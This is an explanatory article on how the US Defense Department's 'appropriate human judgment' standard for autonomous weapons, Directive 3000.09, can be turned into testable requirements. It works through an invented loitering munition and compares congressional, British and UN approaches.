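# How militaries turn "appropriate human judgment" into testable system requirements

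## The standard and the weapons it covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main United States policy on autonomy in weapons, the ability of missiles, drones and guns to find and attack targets with little or no human help. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Department reissued it in January 2023. The directive applies to the whole Department and to every stage of a weapon's life, from design through purchase and testing to use in combat.

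The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment ...". The glossary defines "operator" but not "appropriate", so someone has to decide what the requirement means for a particular weapon before anyone can test the weapon against it.

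### Why the Pentagon left "appropriate" open

In a 2016 statement, the US Mission to the United Nations described "appropriate human judgment" as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates (recounted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). The appropriate level therefore depends on the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the surroundings and the ways the system might fail.

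A single fixed rule would not suit every weapon. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has seconds to fire, usually over open water. If a sailor had to approve each shot, the gun would be too slow to defend the ship. A drone searching a road near a town has more time, but civilians are nearby. Requiring human approval of every shot might be too weak a safeguard in that case, because a tired operator can approve a bad target by reflex.

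The standard does not require a human to approve each attack. It covers autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense defines as those able to attack without further input from an operator, so a rule requiring approval for every attack would leave no weapons for the standard to cover. People can exercise judgment earlier, and before development begins, senior officials check that the design allows for it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander who decides where, when and against what to launch may satisfy the standard even if nobody sees the target before impact.

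The value of judgment exercised this early depends on how well the commander can predict what the weapon will do next, so the testing clauses come directly below the core sentence. They require sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

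Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). "In the loop" usually means that a person must approve each engagement, and "on the loop" that a person watches and can step in. Neither phrase appears in the January 2023 text. The official may have been describing how US forces behave in practice rather than what the policy requires. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly forecasts that a revision might keep the "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", though the directive contains no such requirements.

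A vague standard can gain meaning from the cases decided under it, as "reasonable care" has in negligence law. "Appropriate human judgment" has not gained meaning this way, at least not in public. When DefenseScoop (2023), a defense technology news site, asked about weapons in the directive's review process, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system. Outsiders cannot look up what officials have accepted as appropriate for, say, a radar-hunting drone.

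### Three classes of weapon

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Select" means to identify a particular target or group of targets for attack. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and according to Just Security, it arguably met this definition.

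A newer case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives onto a target with its warhead). Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also calls the V2U fully autonomous, yet says nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. The paper's demanding standard for end-to-end autonomy mostly explains this apparent contradiction. To meet it, a machine must take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition requires much less, and a simple machine can meet it.

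The Department defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American firm AeroVironment, fits this definition. In its earlier versions, an operator flew it for most of the mission and chose the target, and the guidance system could then follow that target even after losing the data link. Semi-autonomous weapons may track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator chooses the target. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers switch on after launch, which crews must fire using procedures that make the chosen target probably the only one the seeker will detect.

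Whether a weapon is acting autonomously can depend on the meaning of "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. That exclusion is explicit in the 2023 glossary, although Just Security treats it as something a reader might infer from the repeated word "particular". An operator who sends a weapon after "any armored vehicle in this valley" has not selected a target in the Department's sense, so the weapon is acting autonomously.

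Just Security does find a real gap in the glossary, though. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the glossary does not settle whether it is still carrying out the operator's choice. The answer may determine whether the weapon needed approval from top Pentagon officials.

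The third class, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, is a subset of the first. These weapons select and engage targets by themselves, but they are designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before damage reaches an unacceptable level. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius 600 and 700 drones in roughly these terms, with an "operator on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which would mean the drones are used as a different class of weapon from the one they were built for.

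The same drone can fit the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. For the purpose of senior approval, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously. The Department also requires combatant commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon outside its exempt category. The difference between the two categories may still be a software setting or a standing order.

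All these rules aim to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department wants the probability and consequences of unintended engagements kept at "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It does not require zero risk, and it rejects the reading that the safest weapon is one that never fires. Testing therefore requires someone to specify what level is acceptable and write down what the commander intended, because otherwise testers have nothing to compare the outcome with.

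### Testing terms and learned components

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. For example, a seeker may be required to detect a certain radar signal at 20 kilometers. If it does so on a test range, it passes verification. But if the enemy switches the radar on for only a few seconds at a time, and the seeker needs longer than that to find it, the seeker fails validation. The distinction matters for human judgment because a system can satisfy every written requirement about its controls and still leave an operator with no time to use them.

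Engineers run developmental tests while they are still designing the system. They test under controlled conditions, often one part at a time, to find faults while they are easier to fix. Operational testing comes later, with typical military users, a complete system and conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The Department of Defense asks for both. It wants evidence that a weapon functions as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and it asks testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which arises from the interaction of parts and surroundings. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing. If engineers change the software after that stage, they repeat some tests to check that the change has not broken an existing safety feature, which is called regression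 testing.

A learned component is software whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build one that recognizes tanks, engineers collect many thousands of images and label each one. A training program then adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the component's answers match the labels as often as possible. The component gives each new image a score, and the weapon treats the object as a tank if the score is above a threshold the engineers chose. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed tanks. Engineers estimate how often the component errs by testing it on labeled images they kept out of the training.

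That estimate holds only for conditions like those in the collected images. If the engineers photographed tanks in summer and the army fights in snow, or if the enemy drapes its vehicles in netting, the true error rate may be far higher. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Engineers can often predict from the code how hand-written rules will behave in a new situation, but the settings of a large learned component are hard to interpret that way, so the evidence has to come mainly from trials.

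A low error rate can also be misleading, because the rate of unintended engagements depends on which vehicles are present as well as on the software. Suppose a recognizer misses 5 tanks in 100 and mistakes 1 civilian truck in 100 for a tank. On a road with 500 trucks and 5 tanks, it will flag about 5 trucks and nearly all the tanks. It will have classified about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, yet roughly half of the vehicles it would attack are civilian.

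Some autonomous weapons have no learned component. A munition that homes on radar, for example, can compare incoming signals with a list that engineers wrote by hand. When the 2023 directive came out, a defense official made the same point in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) and added that AI would probably play a growing part. For weapons that use AI, the Department asks for tests of whether the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and whether engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. It leaves the test methods to other offices. NOTUS correctly writes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, but the directive does require testing.

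### Which weapons skip the senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three top defense officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
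- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

A program office whose weapon falls into one of these groups is exempt from the senior review but from little else. The core sentence, the testing rules and the legal review still apply. The exemptions also give developers a reason to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous, since that label spares them two rounds of senior review. The Department wants them to document the reasons for an exemption at the point where each review would have taken place, but it does not ask them to publish those reasons.

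The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. In 2023 the Department also excluded autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

That last exclusion covers software that only recommends targets, which carries no warhead and applies no force. It displays a proposed target, and a person decides whether to pass it on to a weapon. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. A second Just Security article, drawing on a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, traces its use in targeting back to at least 2019 and the operation that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The boundary is odd, because the Department lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The directive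 therefore applies when a drone's own computer does the cuing, but not when a headquarters server that isn't part of a weapon does it.

### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

Bondar and Mande dispute this boundary in the CSIS paper. They start from the Pentagon's own definition, under which a weapon is autonomous because of what it does without an operator, whatever it is made of. They then apply that definition to the software that coordinates drones in war. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and a single strike by one small piloted drone can occupy three to six people. Software such as Ukraine's Delta system merges the sensor feeds, tracks whose drone is where and assigns tasks. Bondar and Mande expect such software soon to choose targets, and when to strike them, with no human in the loop. It would then be selecting and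 engaging targets in the directive's sense, while officials would still be inspecting the drone that carried out the order. They propose to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent with that ability, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

This argument from consistency is hard to fault. If a program picks the target and launches the drone, reviewing the drone but not the program would be strange. But Bondar and Mande also want the directive to cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader. That wording would cover software that only recommends, and perhaps software that schedules fuel deliveries. Their formal definition would not, because a system that waits for a person's approval does not engage on its own. The two versions of the proposal therefore differ on software that recommends,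 which presents the harder cases today.

Those cases matter because a weapon's tests don't check whether the target was chosen correctly. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war, reportedly because outdated data labeled it as a military facility. An error like that occurs before launch, so a munition that worked perfectly would still hit the wrong target. Under the January 2023 text, a drone that strikes whatever an operator approves is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review, even if software proposed the target and the operator looked at it for two seconds.

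A July 2026 Just Security article argues that no overhaul is needed. It considers the three classes sound and attributes the trouble to loose use of the terms and to weapons that can do more than forces use them to do. It recommends showing how the classes apply to current systems, specifying how tightly an operator must bound a target group, and stating where AI agents that plan operations belong. It also accepts much of the other side's case, allowing that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would strain any policy built around the single weapon. The remaining disagreement is over whether coordinating software should face the directive's tests and approvals now, or whether the Pentagon should first say more clearly what that software is. Much targeting already runs through such software, so waiting leaves the judgment that the directive protects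 increasingly dependent on a product that the directive does not examine.

### The text in force

Only the verb in the core sentence has changed since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), from "shall" to "will". The clauses around it have changed more.

| Subject | November 2012 text | January 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so |
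| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | May not select humans as targets | May select only materiel targets; the exemption now extends to the defense of uncrewed vehicles |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate clause, though a weapon meant to do this would no longer count as semi-autonomous |
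| Artificial intelligence | No separate testing clauses | Tests of robustness and of rapid reprogramming; AI ethical principles apply |

The first row matters most to anyone writing a test. No finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will behave as intended, but a tester can ask how much confidence a given set of trials supports.

A third version of the directive is overdue. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war (the defense secretary's newer title) 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability, for instance, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.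 Robustness includes holding up "outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding test for any learned component. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so it gives little indication of whether the next version will keep the directive's core sentence.

The short timetable worried some in Congress. In a June 12 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who was assigned to update the directive in 2022, was calmer. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, and suggested that Congress put the human role in decisions about force into law. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military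 forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

No revised directive had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued preparing the forces that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo sets a goal of having a new command for autonomous warfare in initial operation by October 1, 2027. The Department may have finished a new text without releasing it, and the White House also ordered a classified annex to its memorandum. But NSPM-11 ordered an update without canceling the existing directive, and missing the deadline does not cancel it either. The January 2023 text remains the latest known version, with no known changes to its clauses on human judgment or testing.

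## Turning the phrase into requirements that can be tested

To make "appropriate levels of human judgment" testable, a weapon program breaks the phrase into requirements. Each requirement states what the system must do under stated conditions, precisely enough for a test to show whether the system does it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, says the directive's clause on human judgment has to become "a testable hypothesis". It does not propose one, so each weapon program has to write its own.

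The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive gives a program a starting point for its requirements. Its testing clauses require a system to work as anticipated, keep to the intended time and area, and stop or request operator input if it can't. The directive also sets rules for the interface. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, show which actions are theirs and which are the system's, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

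These clauses are more specific than "appropriate", but testers can't use them until someone chooses the test conditions and the pass threshold. "Readily understandable", for example, could mean that operators pass a written exam, or that they can stop a mistaken attack with five seconds left.

### Who writes the requirements

The Department of Defense divides this work between offices. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that doesn't use AI. For AI, the under secretary works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on requirements that put into practice the Department's ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer also sets policy on what counts as a testable requirement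 for an AI-enabled system. The military services and Special Operations Command design and develop the weapons, so they have to adapt these requirements and policies to each weapon.

The division leaves a gap in the requirements for the learned component that recognizes targets. The Department wants testable requirements outright for a radio link or a warhead, but for this component it wants testable requirements for ethical principles, and each program has to translate "reliable" into an acceptable rate of mistakes by itself. The under secretary is also supposed to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, which could close the gap, but the directive contains no such thresholds. In its AI guidebook, the Department concedes that metrics for the principles "are not well established".

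The Pentagon's joint requirements process had no set measure or attribute for human judgment either. When the AI guidebook came out in February 2025, the process had four mandatory performance measures, covering force protection, survivability, sustainment and energy, plus attributes for interoperability and exportability. The guidebook expected policies such as the autonomy directive to be incorporated into formal requirements over time, as cybersecurity had been.

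### Why requirements for autonomy fail

Engineers can usually write workable requirements for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behavior. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) explains why, using the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. Systems engineers who don't know autonomy well tend to get the requirements wrong in one of two ways.

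Engineers writing requirements for a robot arm may specify too much or too little. The requirement "The arm shall not contact objects" would prevent the arm from grasping a tool, because the tool is an object. If the engineers instead list the objects to avoid, they can't include everything that might turn up in the workspace. The rules can also become so detailed that the autonomy designer has nothing left to design. Engineers specify too little when they strike out requirements as untestable or not specific enough until only a broad statement remains, and the designer can't tell what the arm needs to do.

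Requirements for weapons can easily contradict each other or be too vague to test. "The munition shall attack armored vehicles" and "the munition shall not attack medical vehicles" conflict when the vehicle is an armored ambulance. Any list of protected vehicles will leave some out. "The munition shall attack only valid targets" removes the contradiction but gives a tester nothing to measure.

These failures happen because an autonomous system has to act in situations that its designers did not foresee, and the same behavior can be right in one situation and wrong in another. The concept of operations is the written account of who will use a system, where, against what and how. It often doesn't help enough, because it is written for people and leaves out whatever they can work out for themselves. For example, a tank crew knows without being told to stop firing at a tank that is already burning,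 but the designer and the tester of an autonomous weapon need that requirement in writing.

The Department of Defense recommends consulting people who know how to test autonomous behavior before the requirements are final. The drafters should describe what the system has to achieve and leave the method open unless it matters, because a machine may do a task best in a way that no human would. They should state which decisions the system is to make, ask for the minimum performance the mission needs, set measurable goals where they can, check the requirements for contradictions, and record the conditions they have assumed. If a weapon has a separate monitor that overrides the autonomy near a set limit (runtime assurance), the requirements should specify what the monitor and the autonomy are each responsible for.

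This takes more work at the start, and the Department of Defense admits that some qualitative goals may be difficult to quantify. Human judgment is surely one of them. A requirement may also be testable in principle but not in practice. The Department warns in the AI guidebook that small changes in conditions can produce large changes in an AI system's results, so a test program may need more trials than it can afford.

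The AI guidebook cautions against requiring a machine to do as well as a person, because such a requirement is ambiguous. The person could be the best operator or an average one, and "as well" could refer to typical performance or to the worst mistakes. People also vary a great deal at the tasks that AI is likely to take over, so two test teams that measured different crews would set different standards. An absolute number avoids that problem, but someone then has to justify the number.

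### The decisions in an attack

An invented loitering munition, with invented figures, can show how a program might turn the phrase "appropriate human judgment" into a test. The munition hunts armored vehicles under one operator's supervision. It spends at most 20 minutes searching a 5-by-5-kilometer box that a commander assigns. When its learned component recognizes an armored vehicle, the munition dives at it unless the operator calls off the attack.

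"Armored vehicles in this box" is a general class of target, so the example munition counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive. It is also operator-supervised, but it searches for targets and does not defend anything, so none of the exemptions apply and it needs the senior review.

To derive the requirements, the program office first lists the decisions in an attack. For each decision, it records who makes it and when, and what that person has to know and be able to do.

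| Decision | Who makes it, and when | What they must know | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | Designers during development; the commander accepts their choice when planning the mission | Which other vehicles the munition tends to confuse with armored ones | Choose another weapon if those vehicles are common in the area |
| Where and how long to search | The commander, while planning | Who else is likely to be in the box during those 20 minutes | Set limits that the munition will keep |
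| Whether to launch | The operator, on the commander's order, minutes before the search | Whether the information behind the plan is still current | Hold or cancel the launch |
| Which vehicle to attack | The munition, during the search | No person decides | No person decides |
| Whether to let the attack go on | The operator, in the last seconds | What the munition is about to hit | Call off the attack in time |

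Much depends on the decision that no person makes, because the commander's choices rely on the munition being predictable. The operator's choice relies on having the information and enough time to act on it. Engineers can measure how predictable the munition is and whether the operator has that information and time.

The list also guards against vague answers about whether a human is in control. The commander chooses the box and the machine chooses the vehicle, so someone who says "the commander decides" and someone who says "the machine decides" can both be right, because they are describing different decisions.

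### Four requirements for the example munition

The program office then turns the entries in the last two columns into requirements, each with conditions and a threshold. It links each requirement to a clause of the directive and to a test.

| Clause in the January 2023 text | Human decision it protects | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish engagements within the intended time and area | Where and how long to search | **R1.** The munition makes no attack outside the box or after the 20 minutes | Simulated flights, and live ones with inert warheads, near the edges of the box and with GPS jamming; one attack outside the limits is a failure |
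| Function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts | What counts as a target | **R2.** The munition attacks a non-target in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with one, shown with 95 percent confidence | Repeated encounters with trucks, buses, tractors and friendly vehicles, in varied weather and terrain; testers count the attacks |
| Stop or ask when unable to keep to the intended limits; clear procedures for switching functions off | Whether to let the attack go on | **R3.** An abort order arrives within 1 second and works until 3 seconds before impact | Timed abort orders at different distances and with radio interference |
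| An interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback | Whether the attack is wrong | **R4.** Trained operators stop at least 90 percent of wrongful attacks staged in trials | Typical operators supervise missions in which testers have mixed wrongful attacks with correct ones |

Each requirement sets out what the munition or its operator has to achieve and leaves the method to the designers. R1, for instance, does not specify how the munition should calculate its position. But the program office still has to define some of the terms in each requirement before testing starts.

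The difficult word in R1 is "attack", which could refer to the start of the munition's dive or to the impact. Suppose an armored vehicle is driving toward the edge of the box at 60 kilometers per hour, and the dive takes 10 seconds. The vehicle covers about 170 meters in that time, so it may have left the box by the time the warhead explodes. If R1 applies at impact, the munition has to abort the dive or avoid attacking vehicles near the edge. If it applies only when the dive begins, the warhead may explode outside the line the commander drew on the map. Impact is the better choice, since the commander drew the line to control where explosions happen.

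R1 also allows no failures, which flights alone can't prove, so testers would need other evidence, such as an analysis of the software that enforces the limits.

For R2, the program office has to define an encounter as one vehicle passing through the camera's view once, however long that takes. If it counted every camera frame as an encounter, at 25 frames per second, a munition that kept each bus in view for a minute would record 1,500 encounters per bus. It could then attack every bus and still have a rate below 1 in 1,000. The 95 percent figure means that a munition whose true rate is worse than 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

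R3 has to be judged together with the length of the dive, because both affect how long the operator has to think. The munition must receive the order at least 3 seconds before impact, and the order may take 1 second to arrive, so the operator has to send it at least 4 seconds before impact. If the dive lasts 10 seconds and the operator's screen shows the target as soon as the dive begins, the operator has 6 seconds to recognize a mistake and act. A faster munition might be better at hitting tanks but leave the operator no time to intervene, even with a perfect radio.

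Jamming makes R3 harder to write because an abort order can't reach the munition if the enemy blocks the radio link. The program office could require the munition to break off whenever it loses the link, which would protect the operator's decision but also give the enemy an easy defense. Or it could let the munition continue, which would remove human supervision while the enemy is interfering. The directive does not settle this for the example munition, so the choice is part of deciding what "appropriate" means.

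An operator could pass R4 by calling off every attack, since that would stop 100 percent of the wrongful ones. The trials therefore need to include correct attacks too, and testers have to record how many of those the operators stop by mistake. The test conditions matter as much as the score, because an operator who has watched empty fields for 19 minutes may perform very differently from one who has just sat down. When a human acts as the monitor, the Department of Defense wants the monitoring to stay effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom.

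R2 and R4 together give a rough estimate of the risk to bystanders. If the munition meets 20 non-targets in the quiet box and finds no armored vehicle, the chance that it starts a wrongful attack is about 2 percent. If it meets 200 in the busy box and again finds no armored vehicle, the chance is about 18 percent. If operators stop 90 percent of these attacks, the chance of a wrongful strike falls to about 0.2 percent in the quiet box and 1.8 percent in the busy one. The same munition is about nine times as dangerous in the busy box, so a commander can't decide whether to send it there from the test results alone.

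Even these figures may be too low, because they are based on the assumption that operators catch the munition's real mistakes as often as staged ones. If the software mistakes a truck under a tarpaulin for a tank, a person watching the same video may make the same mistake.

The munition also needs a target for how often it destroys armored vehicles, because one that never attacked anything would satisfy R1 and R2. The AI guidebook expects programs to trade requirements against one another, accepting a result below the minimum on one if the system does better than hoped on another and the mission still succeeds. Such trades are reasonable for range or speed, but they should exclude requirements that come from the human-judgment clause. If a program office could excuse a failure on R2 because the munition destroyed more tanks than planned, R2 would no longer protect anyone.

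### How Congress, Britain and the UN talks fill in the phrase

Members of the US Congress have also tried to say what the phrase requires. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons to its version of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to:

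- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene in an engagement or end it;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Department policy.

The list overlaps with R3 and R4, since it covers how an operator notices and stops a mistake. It also includes record-keeping, which R1 to R4 lack. If the example munition recorded what its sensors detected and why it classified a vehicle as armored, investigators could find out whether a wrongful strike came from the recognition software or from the mission plan. The committee would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

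But the list contains features, not thresholds. If an abort order took 30 seconds to reach a munition, operators would have a way to intervene, but they couldn't use it during a 10-second dive. Engineers would still have to write a requirement like R3. The committee would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that covered systems work as anticipated, while the year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

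The committee largely followed a bill from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), defines appropriate levels of human judgment by how dangerous a weapon is, not by what a person has to decide, know or be able to do. A weapon is at Level 1 if it poses "little to no risk" to human life or safety should it fail to act as designed, and at Level 2 if the risk is moderate to high. The example munition would obviously be at Level 2, but that would not help its program office work out how many seconds the operator needs. The bill's review criteria for weapons are the same at both levels.

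Other parts of the Coons-Reed bill are more practical. It would require a way for people to disengage or deactivate a weapon that shows unintended or illegal behavior, and reviewers' verification of a weapon would expire after three years. Human supervision would be the default, but the secretary of defense could use a weapon that no operator continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided that no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. This exception would depend on comparing unsupervised weapons with supervised ones, a kind of requirement that the Pentagon's testers find hard to define precisely.

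Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, contributed the idea of "ultimate human responsibility". In the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), he defines it as an ability a human has with respect to a weapon. This helps because testers can check whether a person is able to do something, while responsibility in the ordinary sense is for commanders and courts to judge. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, put more weight on accountability. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) would require the Pentagon to write rules for a clear chain of command over each covered system, including semi-autonomous weapons that use AI only to rank or recommend targets.

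The committee's text combines Kelly's phrase with the old one. It would also ban lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). To apply that ban, a court or an inspector would still have to determine what "appropriate" means for the particular weapon.

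None of this had become law by early December 2026. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the Senate committee approved the defense bill by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it even though it included his amendment. According to the article, the amendment would effectively override the White House's order to rewrite the directive if it survived. The House's early draft was less detailed and would direct the Pentagon to update its own policies (Nextgov, *Tech bills of the week*, 2026). On July 23 the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill (BillTrack50, 2026). The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was still a draft on December 8. The Senate committee's wording will bind the Pentagon only if it is in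 the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", and its policy since 2022 has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without it. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers all military AI and requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers who are responsible for it. A British team still has to work out what human involvement is appropriate for its own weapon in context and turn that into numbers.

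States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Their draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The added word "control" could matter if a commander uses good judgment in choosing a box but then has no control over the munition for the next 20 minutes. That could satisfy the American phrase, but a state could plausibly argue that it fails the Geneva one. Such a state would need R3, while an American program might be able to do without it.

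The Geneva group's 2023 report also came close to R1. The group agreed that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, and should train operators. Under its mandate, the group was working toward the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. Any resulting protocol would bind a state only after that state ratified it, and weapons engineers would still have to specify the size of the area and the number of minutes.

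### Whether the numbers replace judgment

R1 to R4 measure a boundary, a recognition system, a radio link and an operator's ability to spot mistakes, but they don't measure judgment. A good commander may decide not to attack a tank because it is parked beside a farmhouse, or because its crew seems about to surrender. An operator could score 100 percent on R4 without making a decision like that, since the trial only tests whether the operator can tell a tank from a truck.

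People also change their behavior to meet numerical targets. In the AI guidebook's example, an office rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work and returned forms. Similarly, a contractor who has to reach 90 percent on R4 has a reason to favor trials with mistakes that are easy to catch, such as a red bus on an empty road. That would raise the score without making operators better at catching the mistakes that matter. The Pentagon might end up with a fixed checklist, even though it left "appropriate" vague so that it could vary with the situation.

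Part of this objection can be answered. The directive requires designers to build weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment, not to guarantee wise decisions, and whether a weapon allows judgment depends on things that can be measured. If an abort order takes 12 seconds to arrive and the dive lasts 10, an order sent during the dive will arrive too late, which testers can establish without a theory of judgment. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. Failing R3 shows that the operator has no last chance to intervene, while passing it shows only that the operator would have time to do so.

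The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in the AI guidebook. It considers the ethical principles generally hard to quantify. But for the principle that AI should be governable, it says a well-designed test program can readily examine the flow of information and whether human control is practical in realistic conditions.

Choosing an error threshold is itself a judgment about the use of force, and a written requirement makes that judgment visible. Without a number, testers would still have to decide when to pass a weapon, and they or the contractor would apply their own unstated limit on mistakes. Once R2 sets the limit at 1 in 1,000, an official has to sign for that figure, and others can ask why it isn't 1 in 10,000.

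An assurance case can stop people from treating the four numbers as the whole standard. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends starting with a broad claim, dividing it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one, and recording "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. For the example munition, the broad claim would be that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over its attacks. R1 to R4 would support narrower claims. One defeater for R4 might be that the operators knew testers would stage mistakes and watched more closely than they would in combat. A reviewer could then reject the broad claim even though the munition had passed all four tests.

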